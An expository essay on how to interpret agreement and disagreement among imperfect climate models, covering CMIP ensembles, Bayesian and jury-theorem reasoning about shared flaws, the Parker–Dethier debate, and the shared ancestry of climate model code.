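# Comparing several imperfect models of the same system: what their agreement and disagreement show

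## What a model, a model ensemble and a model error are

A forecaster's model is a set of equations or rules for calculating how some part of the world behaves, such as the atmosphere, an epidemic or a national economy. Different groups often build different models of the same system, and all of them leave out or misdescribe something. Forecasters therefore have to decide what to believe when the models agree and when they disagree. Weather forecasters compared and combined models before climate scientists did. But climate scientists have had to judge sets of models whose answers can't be checked for decades, and much of the vocabulary for that problem comes from them.

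Suppose five research groups each use their own climate model to calculate how much the world will warm over the next fifty years if emissions follow a certain path. Their answers are 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 degrees, all above 2. Nobody can check this for fifty years, but someone has to decide now how high to build a sea wall. How much more confident that person should be with five answers than with one depends on how the models could be wrong, especially on whether they could all be wrong in the same direction.

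### Structure, parameters and scenario

Someone who wants to predict a town's electricity demand from the day's temperature might use a straight line, one of the simplest models: demand = a + b × temperature. The straight-line form is the model's structure. The numbers a and b are its parameters, and they can usually be estimated reasonably well from past data on demand. But if people in the town use electricity for both heating and cooling, demand rises on cold days and hot ones, and no values of a and b will make the line correct. This is a structural error, a difference between the model's equations and the workings of the real system that remains whatever parameters are chosen. More data would give more precise estimates of a and b but would not remove the error.

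A global climate model has the same two ingredients on a much larger scale. Modellers divide the atmosphere and ocean into cells, around 150 kilometres across in 2020, and write equations for the flow of heat, water vapour and other quantities between cells (*The Philosophy of Climate Science*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A supercomputer then advances the simulation about half an hour at a time. Typical clouds are much smaller than a cell, so the model cannot simulate them directly. Modellers instead use a formula that gives the net effect of clouds in each cell from conditions such as temperature and humidity. This is called parameterisation, although the form of the formula belongs to the model's structure and only the numbers in it are parameters. Models differ in these formulas, in the shape of their grids and in their numerical methods. In *Developing Guidelines for working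 with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026) identify the formulas for clouds and turbulence as particularly uncertain.

To run such a model, one also has to supply a starting state and the outside conditions, chiefly how much greenhouse gas the air holds in each year. One can write the whole calculation as

y = f(x₀, θ, s)

where y is the answer, x₀ the starting state, θ the parameters, s the scenario (the assumed path of outside conditions) and f the structure.

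A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whereas a projection is a claim about what would happen under a stated scenario. Tomorrow's weather forecast needs no scenario, because today's emissions won't noticeably change tomorrow's weather, but an estimate of warming fifty years from now does need one. If actual emissions differ from those in the scenario, a mismatch between the projection and the outcome may not be due to model error. A fair test therefore has to rerun the model with the emissions that actually occurred.

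### "All models are wrong"

The idea that every model has errors is usually expressed as "All models are wrong, but some are useful", a saying from the British statistician George Box. Rick Wicklin traced the wording in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), a post on the blog of the statistical software company SAS. A 1976 article by Box contains "all models are wrong" twice, but not the second half of the saying. The full sentence first appeared as a section heading in a paper that Box presented at a conference in April 1978 and published in 1979. Many people cite a 1987 textbook instead.

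In 1976 Box argued that scientists should look for a simple model that describes the phenomenon well enough, since no amount of elaboration will produce a correct one. They should then be "alert to what is importantly wrong" with the model, and not worry about minor errors while there are serious ones.

Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, used the ideal gas law as an example of a useful but imperfect model. The law, PV = RT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often close, and its form is informative because it follows from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought the only question to ask of such a model was whether it is illuminating and useful, not whether it is true, since no model contains the whole truth. The paper also shows why there is always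 more that could be added to a model. Suppose a statistician assumes that a model's random errors follow the bell curve. Extreme errors may be more common than that, so the statistician adds a parameter to allow for them. But the distribution might also be lopsided, each error might depend on earlier ones, and the main equation might be wrong too.

A forecaster has to find out which of a model's errors matter. The ideal gas law works well for the air in a bicycle tyre and badly for steam about to condense, and people found that out by measuring gases. Which errors matter also depends on what the model is used for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Parker holds that nobody can confirm a climate model as a whole, only its adequacy for a particular purpose. The same model might be good enough for predicting global temperature in 2100 but unreliable for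 global rainfall.

Box's saying also doesn't settle whether to use a model at all. *When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports the argument of two critics, Pilkey and Pilkey-Jarvis, that models predicting climate and sea level decades ahead give an illusion of accuracy, and that decision-makers would be much better off without such predictions. Someone who fully accepts Box's saying could agree with them or keep using the models.

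### Four uncertainties and the ensembles that sample them

A modeller using the formula y = f(x₀, θ, s) can be unsure about f, x₀, θ or s. Modellers explore each uncertainty by running the calculation many times and changing only that term. The set of runs is called an ensemble.

| What is uncertain | Ensemble that samples it |
|---|---|
| Starting state (x₀) | Many runs of one model from slightly different starting states: an initial-condition ensemble |
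| Parameters (θ) | Many runs of one model with different parameter values: a perturbed-parameter ensemble |
| Structure (f) | Runs of several different models: a multi-model ensemble |
| Scenario (s) | Runs of the same model or models under several scenarios |

Measurements are imperfect, so a model's starting state is uncertain. This matters in a chaotic system because a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one later, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz noticed when a slight rounding error changed the course of a simple simulation. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, call this a solved problem, because modellers can run the model from many starting states that fit the observations and see how far the runs diverge. This assumes that the equations are right. Climate scientists also use such runs to separate random variation from a model's underlying response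 to greenhouse gases. They call a set with enough runs to do this a large ensemble.

A perturbed-parameter ensemble tests a single model by running it with different parameter values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies it as a special kind of multi-model ensemble. Katzenberger and colleagues keep the two separate, with good reason. Every run in a perturbed-parameter ensemble uses the same equations, so a fault in the equations will be in every run.

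Structure is the hardest of the four to sample. Starting states and parameters are lists of numbers, so a modeller can at least say what range to cover, but no comparable list of possible equations exists. Thompson and Smith point out that uncountably many structures are possible, and they see no clear reason why a multi-model ensemble should represent a probability distribution.

Researchers usually don't assign probabilities to scenarios. They fix a few paths of social, political and economic development and report the results for each, as Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. A comparison of models has to hold the scenario fixed, because if one group assumes high emissions and another low, their answers will differ even if their models are identical. Some researchers combine several kinds of ensemble into a "grand ensemble",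 and their choice of scenarios, models and runs affects how large each source of uncertainty appears to be.

### CMIP and ensembles of opportunity

Much of the evidence on how sets of models behave comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate-modelling groups around the world run the same experiments and store the results in a standard format. The World Climate Research Programme coordinates the project, which followed a comparison of atmosphere-only models that began in 1990. One standard experiment gives each model the greenhouse gases and other outside influences of the twentieth century, so that researchers can compare the results with the observed record. Another abruptly doubles or quadruples carbon dioxide, and researchers use the results to derive the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling. Others follow possible paths of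 future emissions. The project works in rounds, including CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, and a seventh is on its way. Katzenberger and colleagues counted over 84 models from at least 43 institutes as of April 2026. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, uses multi-model ensembles as its standard way of presenting projections.

CMIP collects the models that institutions with the resources and interest choose to submit, without designing the collection as a sample. Climate scientists call the result an "ensemble of opportunity", a name that Abramowitz and colleagues consider optimistic. The contributors range from old, well-funded centres to newer groups that run adapted versions of existing models, so some members share ideas and even code. Designing a proper sample would be conceptually difficult, and running it would take a lot of computing time,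 since a single simulated century takes weeks or months on a supercomputer. In other fields, too, forecasters tend to assemble sets of models from those that people have already built.

An opinion pollster draws names at random from a list of voters, and the random draw justifies generalizing from the sample to the country. CMIP has no such list of models and makes no random draw, so if 17 of 20 models show a region drying, it does not follow that the chance of drying is 85 percent. The three models that disagree might be the only ones that handle the relevant clouds properly, or they might equally be the same model under three names.

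### Agreement, spread and shared error

According to Abramowitz and colleagues, researchers hope that agreement among the models in an ensemble means a result is robust. More ambitiously, they hope that the distribution of the models' answers approximates the probability of each outcome. Both hopes need a definition before anyone can assess them.

By Parker's criterion, a set of simulations agrees that a hypothesis is true when the output of every simulation, read as a statement about the real system, entails the hypothesis. The five models with answers from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees agree that warming will exceed 2 degrees. They do not agree that it will exceed 3.2 degrees, because only two of the outputs entail that. Agreement therefore always concerns a stated hypothesis, and almost any set of models will agree on a vague enough one. All five, for example, agree that the warming will lie between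 0 and 10 degrees. The philosopher Dethier likewise says that models agree when all of them generate a result that indicates the hypothesis is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a looser standard and calls a result robust if "all or most" models show it. Whether agreement deserves any weight is a separate question. The hope that it does goes back at least to Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), which located truth where "independent lies" intersect.

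Spread is how far apart the models' answers to the same question are. One measure is the range, which here is 3.8 − 2.2 = 1.6 degrees. Another is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The five answers have a mean of 3.0, and their distances from it are 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the variance is 0.32. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.57 degrees.

We can calculate agreement and spread without looking at the real system. Suppose the warming after fifty years turns out to be 1.7 degrees. Then every model was too high, by 0.5 to 2.1 degrees, so what the five agreed on was false. This is a shared error, an error that all or most of the models make in the same direction. The mean was off by 1.3 degrees, more than twice the standard deviation, and nobody could have calculated that error from the five answers beforehand.

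### Why long-range forecasters cannot simply check

The usual remedy for shared error is to make forecasts and count how often they turn out right. Thompson and Smith call a task "weather-like" when there are many chances to do this. Forecasting the closing value of an exchange rate or the price of Brent crude oil also qualifies, they note in another version of their essay, because the same system can produce hundreds or thousands of forecasts and each can soon be checked against the outcome. The statistician Leonard Smith writes in *Predictability and Understanding of Our Climate Risk* that weather forecasters have seen their simulations go wrong for decades, sometimes daily, and that a four-day forecast is now about as uncertain as a two-day forecast used to be.

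In a "climate-like" task, the outcomes arrive too late to test a model while it is still in use. Daily forecasts can be checked 365 times a year, but a fifty-year projection can't be checked until fifty years have passed, by which time its makers will have replaced the model, probably several times. Smith (2014), in *Clarity before Consensus*, calls it a "brute fact" that a climate model's lifetime is shorter than the lead time of its forecasts.

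Researchers judge climate models by how well they reproduce past and present climate. Katzenberger and colleagues state the assumption behind this, which is that a model that does badly on some phenomenon in the past will also do badly on it in the future. This seems a reasonable way to catch bad models, but a good fit is a weaker reason to trust a model, because modellers may already have used the same observations to set its parameters. Strong warming would also take the climate outside anything in the record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a model whose parameters come from a world with ice on the Arctic Ocean, and which may fail once the ice has melted and different processes take over. Thompson and Smith likewise find that tests on data the modellers already had can easily show that a model is inadequate, but have limited power to show that it is adequate.

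Confidence in a prediction can rest partly on physical understanding. Scientists' confidence that the world will go on warming usually rests more on their understanding of the greenhouse effect, with which the models are consistent, than on the models' output. Physical understanding gives much less support to a forecast of how summer rainfall will change in one region, so a forecaster who sees the models agree has to work out how strong that agreement is as evidence.

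## When agreement among models is evidence

Agreement among models supports a hypothesis only if the models are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that warming will exceed 2 degrees, ¬H the negation of H, and E the observation that every model indicates H. Then

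P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)] × [P(H) / P(¬H)]

where P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true. The last term is the odds on H before anyone looked at the models, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The factor in between, P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H), is the likelihood ratio. Agreement raises the odds on H if the ratio is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1.

Agreement among models is evidence for H only if it is more probable when H is true than when H is false. Suppose every modelling group treats warming below 2 degrees as a sign of a bug and keeps adjusting its model until the number rises. The models will then agree on H whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement is not evidence for H.

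### Ten independent models

Suppose each model indicates H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. If one model indicates H, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the probability of H from 50 percent to 73 percent.

With two models, the forecaster needs the probability that both indicate H. If e₁ and e₂ stand for their indications,

P(e₁ and e₂ | H) = P(e₁ | H) × P(e₂ | e₁, H)

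The last factor is the probability that the second model indicates H, given that H is true and that the first model has indicated it. If the models' results are conditionally independent given H, meaning that once H is known to be true, the first result doesn't change the probability of the second, this factor equals P(e₂ | H), or 0.8. If the results are also conditionally independent given ¬H, the likelihood ratio for the two models together is the product of their separate ratios. Otherwise, multiplying the ratios is not valid in general.

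Models' answers can be correlated and still be conditionally independent. Two good thermometers in one room rise and fall together all day because the room warms and cools. Their conditional independence depends on whether, at a given true temperature, an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

Suppose each of ten models has a 0.8 probability of indicating H if H is true and a 0.3 probability if H is false. If the models are conditionally independent and all indicate H, their combined likelihood ratio is (0.8 / 0.3)¹⁰, or about 18,000. Someone who initially gave H a 1 in 1,000 chance would end up about 95 percent confident. This is the intuition behind trusting agreement, but it depends on the models being independent. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) complained that climate modellers often drew confidence from agreement although nobody had assessed how independent the models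 were.

### A flaw that all the models share

Now add a 10 percent chance that the models share a flaw, perhaps a common formula for clouds, that makes every one of them indicate H whatever the truth. Otherwise they behave as before. The likelihood ratio for n models that all indicate H becomes

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ)

| Models, all indicating H | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | Confidence in H with the flaw, from even odds |
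|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 3 | 19 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 135 | 3.9 | 79% |
| 10 | 18,000 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 20 | 330 million | 1.1 | 52% |

The evidence for H is strongest when three models agree, and agreement among ten is slightly weaker evidence than the result of one. Without the flaw, all ten models would indicate H only 11 percent of the time even if H were true, whereas with the flaw they always agree. Unanimity is therefore also evidence of the flaw. For someone who starts at even odds on H, agreement among ten models raises the probability of the flaw from 10 to 67 percent.

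If nine models indicate H and one doesn't, that is much stronger evidence for H than if all ten do, because the one exception rules out the flaw. The ratio is then about 1,950. It is this high only because the flaw in the example always makes every model indicate H. If the flaw instead made each model indicate H with probability 0.9, the ratio would be 3.8 when all ten models indicate H and 7.2 when nine do.

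Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed the same effect in *Too good to be true*. In their main example, archaeologists test a Roman pot for a trace element to find out whether it came from Britain or Italy, and the test is wrong 30 percent of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a maker who added the element, and such a pot tests positive 90 percent of the time wherever it was made. As positive results accumulate, the probability that the pot is British rises until the fifth and then falls back towards 50 percent. They also analysed police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 95 percent. They see the same reasoning in an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn him.

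The probability need not keep falling. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the tests remain slightly informative even when the hidden fault is present, enough further results will eventually raise it again. This is little help to a forecaster who has a few dozen models and no way to build hundreds more.

A shared flaw also sets a limit that holds however many models there are and however good they are. Let c be the probability of a flaw that guarantees agreement on H. The top of the likelihood ratio is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom is the probability that all the models indicate H when H is false, and it can't be less than c, since the flaw alone makes them do so that often. Hence

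P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H) ≤ 1/c

The ratio can never pass 10 if c is 10 percent, or 100 if c is 1 percent. In the second case, models like those in the example reach only 27, with five of them. Only nearly perfect models would get close to the limit. After the first few models, a forecaster has more to gain from finding out whether they share a flaw than from adding another similar model.

If c is uncertain, the cap depends on its average value. For example, if c is equally likely to be 1 or 30 percent, the average is 15.5 percent and the cap is about 6.5. Most of that average comes from the 30 percent possibility. Strictly, the c in the cap is the chance of the flaw when H is false, which matters if the flaw is more likely in that case.

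A flaw that can only push models towards H does not weaken the evidence from their agreement that H is false. If all ten models in the example indicated that H was false, the ratio in favour of ¬H would be (0.7 / 0.2)¹⁰, or about 276,000, with or without the possible flaw.

### Majorities and correlated votes

Models rarely agree unanimously, and climate scientists often speak of "model democracy", or "one model, one vote". Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, concerns votes on a question with two possible answers. If each voter has the same probability, above 0.5, of answering correctly, and the voters err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than wrong, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved in 1989 that the voters' probabilities can differ, as long as their average exceeds 0.5. If the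 average is below 0.5, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as voters are added.

The confidence a particular vote deserves depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Because the advisers are independent, an 8-to-6 vote is no stronger evidence than a 2-to-0 vote.

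Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in 1992. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha derived conditions under which a majority still does better than its average member, and showed that negative dependence can help, because when one voter is wrong, another tends to be right. Strong positive correlation can keep the majority from ever approaching certainty. Kaniovski (2008) proved that adding members to a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate, up to a certain size.

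If H is false, the shared flaw has a 10 percent chance of making every model wrong, so the majority can't be right more than 90 percent of the time. Yet the errors of any two models then have a correlation of only about 0.19, which might look harmless to someone checking the models in pairs. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* makes the general point that the majority's accuracy can vary widely even when the pairwise correlations are the same.

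Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, showed that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters (how much their votes vary together) becomes small as the group grows. Adding models that might share the existing models' flaw doesn't meet this condition, because the average covariance doesn't shrink.

### Parker's three arguments

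In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked what could justify giving special weight to a result on which models agree. She considered arguments that agreement makes a hypothesis likely to be true, that it should significantly increase scientists' confidence, and that it makes their evidence more secure. She found that scientists couldn't show that the climate models of the day met the conditions for any of these arguments, and she reached the same conclusion in a revised version in 2018. Her conclusion applies to "interesting" hypotheses, which scientists want to investigate and don't already consider very likely to be true or false. Most are quantitative claims about global or regional climate over decades or centuries.

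According to the argument to truth, if at least one model is right about H and all the models agree about it, their answer is right. So the forecaster only has to show that the set probably contains a model that is right about H. The forecaster could do this by building a set that thoroughly covers the plausible models, or by pointing to a record in which at least one member was usually right. But CMIP is an ensemble of opportunity, nobody knows the full range of plausible models, and few long-range projections have reached the dates they forecast. In the worked example, if H is false, the chance that all ten models are wrong is about 6 in a million when they are independent. The possible flaw raises that chance to just over 10 percent.

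The argument to greater confidence has a weaker conclusion, since agreement could raise the probability of H without making H likely. Parker considers three versions, which use Bayes' theorem, use Condorcet's jury theorem, or treat the models as a statistical sample. The Bayesian version works only if agreement is more probable when H is true than when it is false. Parker doubts that scientists can establish this, because the models leave out some processes, idealize others in the same way, and tend to make errors together. The Condorcet version raises the same doubts about the models' reliability and independence, and the sampling version requires a statistical sample of models, which nobody has drawn. Parker thinks the value of the models' results as evidence on such questions is largely unknown, but she does not claim that the results count against H.

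Security, an idea Parker takes from the philosopher Kent Staley, concerns how easily a claim to have evidence could be defeated. A model's result is evidence for H only if certain assumptions about the model are good enough. If a second model supports H through assumptions that could hold even if the first model's fail, scientists have a backup. Two models with the same doubtful cloud formula can't back each other up if that formula fails. The second model's result must also be evidence in its own right, and Parker thinks scientists often can't establish that either.

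The evidence for warming itself has never been limited to agreement among models, so none of this casts doubt on it. In *Climate Science*, Parker (2024) also cites the physics of the greenhouse effect, changes already observed, and evidence about past climates.

The IPCC's 2021 report counted a projected change at a point on the map as a robust signal only if at least 80 percent of the models agreed on its direction and at least 66 percent showed a change that stood out from natural variability. According to Parker, the IPCC did not claim that meeting this standard made a projection likely to be correct. Its 2013 report had emphasized that confidence can't be inferred from agreement without considering how dependent the models are on one another and how well they represent the relevant processes.

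### Dethier's reply

Strict independence is more than agreement needs in order to count as evidence. That is the starting point of Corey Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* (2024), who accepts much of Parker's description of the models' defects but not what she infers from them. Dethier uses a formula from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold that splits the likelihood ratio for a whole set of results into two parts:

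P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H) = [S(E, H) / S(E, ¬H)] × [product of the models' separate likelihood ratios]

Here S(E, H) is the probability that all the results occur together if H is true, divided by what that probability would be if the results were independent. It equals 1 if the results are independent and is greater than 1 if they cluster more than independent results would. S(E, ¬H) is the same ratio if H is false. Dependence therefore weakens the evidence only if the results cluster more strongly when H is false than when H is true.

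Dethier derives two conditions that together guarantee that the results support H. First, the results must converge, meaning that each model's result, taken alone, is more probable if H is true than if it is false. Second, they must be weakly varied, meaning that S(E, ¬H) / S(E, H) is smaller than the product of the separate likelihood ratios. Any advantage ¬H has in explaining why the results cluster must therefore be too small to cancel the support that the results give H individually.

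Convergence fails only if learning that a model indicates H should make us less confident in H. Dethier finds this implausible for models that researchers have studied and tested thoroughly, unless there is specific evidence of it. Omissions and idealizations usually justify wider margins of error, not the belief that the truth lies somewhere else entirely. But if scientists knew, for example, that a model left out a process that would add 3 degrees to its climate sensitivity, its estimate of 2 degrees would be a reason to think that the true value lay outside the range from 1.5 to 4.5.

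Weak variation can fail even when every model is informative. Suppose two models each indicate H with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false, so each alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that they err independently if H is true but always err together if H is false. Both then indicate H 36 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio for their agreement on H is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, so it counts slightly against H. Dethier replies that if models had this joint defect, tests should have shown a link between agreement and error. Published work on climate models found instead that when the models get something wrong, they tend to disagree about it.

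Dethier also gives an example to show how little is needed for agreement to be strong evidence. Ten models agree on H, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and ¬H explains the clustering five times as well as H does. The joint ratio is 1.5¹⁰ / 5, or about 12, which would take someone from even odds to more than 90 percent confidence in H. Dethier calls these assumptions pessimistic, if anything.

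### How much of the agreement a flaw could explain

The worked example with the shared flaw meets both of Dethier's conditions. Once the possible flaw is included, each model alone has a ratio of 2.2, so the results converge. The product for ten models is about 2,860. ¬H explains the clustering about 1,450 times as well as H does, which is less than 2,860, so the results are weakly varied. Dividing 2,860 by 1,450 gives 2.0, as before. Dethier is right that the agreement supports H, but Parker could fairly reply that agreement among ten models raises the probability of H only from 50 to 66 percent.

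So the disagreement is largely about the size of the penalty for clustering. The 1/c cap shows that Dethier's factor of five is not generous to the sceptic, because a joint ratio of 12 is impossible if there is more than about a 9 percent chance that a shared flaw would make all ten models indicate H when H is false. A chance below 9 percent may be reasonable for a question about global temperature, where the physics is well understood, but it is much harder to defend for summer rainfall in one region.

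Dethier's appeal to past testing helps only where the tests could have exposed the flaw. Tests against today's climate may not reveal that a shared cloud formula fails in a much warmer one. Dethier replies that the mere possibility of undetected error does not show that the models are unreliable, and that a reasonable person can treat their agreement as evidence without being reckless. That seems right, but the probability of a shared, undetected error still limits how confident their agreement should make us.

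In her 2024 book, Parker raises a different problem. If the true value is often close to the threshold between yes and no, even a small bias shared by many models can make them wrong more often than right. Suppose the question is whether warming will exceed 3 degrees, and the models' errors follow a bell curve centered on 0.2 degrees too warm, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. If the true warming is 2.9 degrees, each model has an 84 percent chance of wrongly answering yes. This violates Condorcet's condition but not convergence, because each model is still more likely to answer yes if the true warming is 3.1 degrees, when the chance is 99.9 percent. A yes is only about 1.2 times as likely in the second case as in the first, so it is still evidence, but very weak evidence.

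Parker also suggests using agreement to learn about the models themselves. Suppose a forecaster uses ten independent models to answer many questions of one type, such as whether summer rainfall will rise or fall at different places. If each model is right 90 percent of the time, at least nine will agree on 74 percent of the questions. If each is right only half the time, at least nine will agree on about 2 percent. Frequent near-unanimity is therefore strong evidence against middling reliability. But models that are nearly always wrong would also agree often, so the forecaster needs other grounds for dismissing that possibility. Parker assumes that most of the models are about equally reliable and that the set is equivalent to at least half a dozen independent models. Without the second assumption, the forecaster could mistake a shared flaw for reliability, since a shared flaw also produces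 frequent agreement.

### Ranges that overlap

Like Parker, Dethier thinks agreement among models is rarely useful at the research frontier, but attributes this to the questions scientists ask there. The arguments so far compare a hypothesis with its negation, such as whether climate sensitivity lies between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees or outside that range. Scientists more often want to know which of several ranges to believe. If every model's estimate lies between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, every estimate also lies between 1 and 5. The models agree on both ranges, so agreement on a range isn't enough to show that the evidence favours it over another.

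Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the truth lies in the narrow range, a 20 percent chance that it lies in the two strips that the wider range adds, and a 20 percent chance that it lies outside both ranges. All the models then land in the narrow range. Suppose the probability of this was 50 percent if the truth is in the narrow range, 10 percent if it is in the strips and 5 percent if it is further out. The probability of the narrow range rises from 60 to 91 percent, and that of the wider range from 80 to 97 percent. The wider range is still more probable because it includes the narrow one, but the narrow range's probability has risen from 75 to 94 percent of the wider range's. If the probability for the strips had been 90 percent instead of 10, that share would have fallen to 63 percent. The models agree on both ranges in either case, so the forecaster can't tell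 from their agreement alone which case applies.

Dethier accepts that clustered estimates are informative. If every model's estimate falls between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, it would be absurd to have no reason to prefer that range to one from −100 to 100. But the reason comes from how the estimates are distributed, not from the bare fact that the models agree. Dethier therefore expects ordinary statistical methods to extract more information from the same models than agreement alone provides.

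Agreement among estimates can single out one range of values if scientists know how large each estimate's error is likely to be. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared several experimental estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. He understood the experiments well enough to set limits on how large their errors could be, so he could check whether any one range of values fell within all those limits. Climate modellers seldom have error limits narrow enough to do the same.

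The IPCC's treatment of climate sensitivity in 2013 fits Dethier's account. It judged that sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, lowering the bottom of the range from the 2 degrees in its previous report. The models' own estimates ran from 2.1 to 4.7 degrees, a different range from the IPCC's, which was based on several kinds of evidence.

The public and its governments more often have yes-or-no questions, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, and Dethier thinks agreement among models is more useful for answering these. Someone planning a sea wall may want to know whether the sea will rise above an existing wall. Agreement can help answer that yes-or-no question, though flaws the models share limit how much it helps. The planner may also need to decide how high to build a new wall. That depends on how likely each of many possible sea levels is, and agreement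 that the sea will rise does not establish those probabilities.

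## Why separately built models make the same mistakes, and how dependence is measured

In *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (2010), Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton complained that the independence of models goes unexamined, based on a rough survey of six leading climate journals since 1990. They found 118 articles that treated agreement among models as a reason to trust a result. They found no discussion of how independent the models would have to be for their agreement to confirm anything, and only one limited attempt to develop a way to measure independence. Independence matters because, as they remark, nobody is surprised when very similar microscopes give very similar views of the same slide. They mention, for example, that 18 of 19 models showed the southwestern United States becoming drier over the next century. That could amount to 18 pieces of evidence or to something closer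 to one, depending on how independent the models are.

Researchers who averaged models tended to assume that each group makes its own approximation errors when it turns the equations of the atmosphere into computer code. Pirtle and colleagues reply that these are only one kind of error, so different code isn't enough to make models independent.

### How models come to share errors

The simplest reason separately built models make the same mistakes is that they share components. Climate models combine components for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, and modellers often take a whole component from another group. The Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as the British HadGEM3 models, according to *ClimateSet* (2023). These models therefore share any mistakes in that component.

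Climate modeling groups that share no code still learn from the same textbooks and take formulas from the same journals, so two of their models may contain the same cloud formula. Every model also leaves out any process that climate scientists haven't yet discovered.

Some of this sharing is harmless. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that models ought to be alike wherever observations have settled how a process works. Two models are not necessarily dependent just because both use the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. Independence matters for processes that observations have not settled and for those that no model can represent properly. Two models can therefore be independent in how they treat clouds but dependent in how they treat sea ice. Which of these matters depends on what is being forecast.

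Models that otherwise have nothing in common can make the same error because they share input data and tuning. Modellers tune a model by adjusting its uncertain parameters until it reproduces the observed climate. Suppose the world has warmed by 1 degree, and every group uses the same estimate of the extra heat that caused it, 2 watts per square metre. Ignoring the delay caused by the oceans, each group will tune its model to warm by 0.5 degrees per watt. If the true figure was 1.5 watts, the real climate warms by 0.67 degrees per watt, so every model's response is a quarter too low.

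Tuning models to the same record also makes them look more alike than the evidence requires. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007, quoted by Pirtle and colleagues) noted that scientists who are satisfied with a model rarely look for another set of parameters that fits the observations equally well but gives a different projection. The number of such alternatives is therefore unknown.

The last reason models may share errors is limited computing power. No group has enough of it to use cells small enough to simulate clouds directly. Groups instead use different formulas, but all of these approximate the same missing detail, and their errors may be in the same direction. Modellers also make simplifying assumptions they know are false, such as one NASA model's assumption that land is only 3.5 metres deep. Groups with similar computers have reason to make similar simplifications.

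### Families of climate models

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, measured how much climate model code has been copied. They pieced together the ancestry of 167 models from published papers, CMIP records and modelling centres' websites. Of these models, 114 had taken part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They concentrated on the atmospheric component, because differences in how models simulate clouds cause most of the differences in climate sensitivity. They grouped models by their oldest ancestor, which gave 14 families in the draft and 12 main ones in the 2023 version.

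The models came from 38 institutes or groups of institutes, so counting institutes overstates the number of separate origins roughly threefold. Counting families also involves some judgement. The two largest families, descended from the American model CCM and the model of the European weather centre ECMWF, have a common ancestor. Kuma and colleagues counted them as separate families because they split in the 1980s and have each grown large and diverse since.

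Three families supplied about 70 percent of the model runs in CMIP6, up from about half in CMIP3 and CMIP5. These families grew partly because other groups could get their code. Anyone can download the CCM code, and many European centres have a licence for ECMWF's, while the Canadian and Russian groups have mostly not shared theirs. The number of models that give a particular answer therefore depends partly on software licences.

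Family membership predicts climate sensitivity only in some families. In CMIP6, all six descendants of the British model HadAM and all the models in the French IPSL family were more sensitive than the average model. All five descendants of a model from the University of California, Los Angeles, were less sensitive. But the 17 models in the CCM family and the 14 in the ECMWF family spread widely on both sides of the average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research centre, attributes this to tuning. A group that borrows a component has to adjust its parameters to suit the rest of the model, which can substantially change the model's behaviour.

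Unequal family sizes can also make a change in the mix of models look like new knowledge about the climate. The models' average climate sensitivity rose by 0.47 degrees between CMIP5 and CMIP6. When Kuma and colleagues gave each ancestral line equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants, the rise shrank to 0.06 degrees, so much of it may reflect which families submitted more models. But the same weighting widened the gap between the two rounds in the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide, so family size can't fully explain the differences between them.

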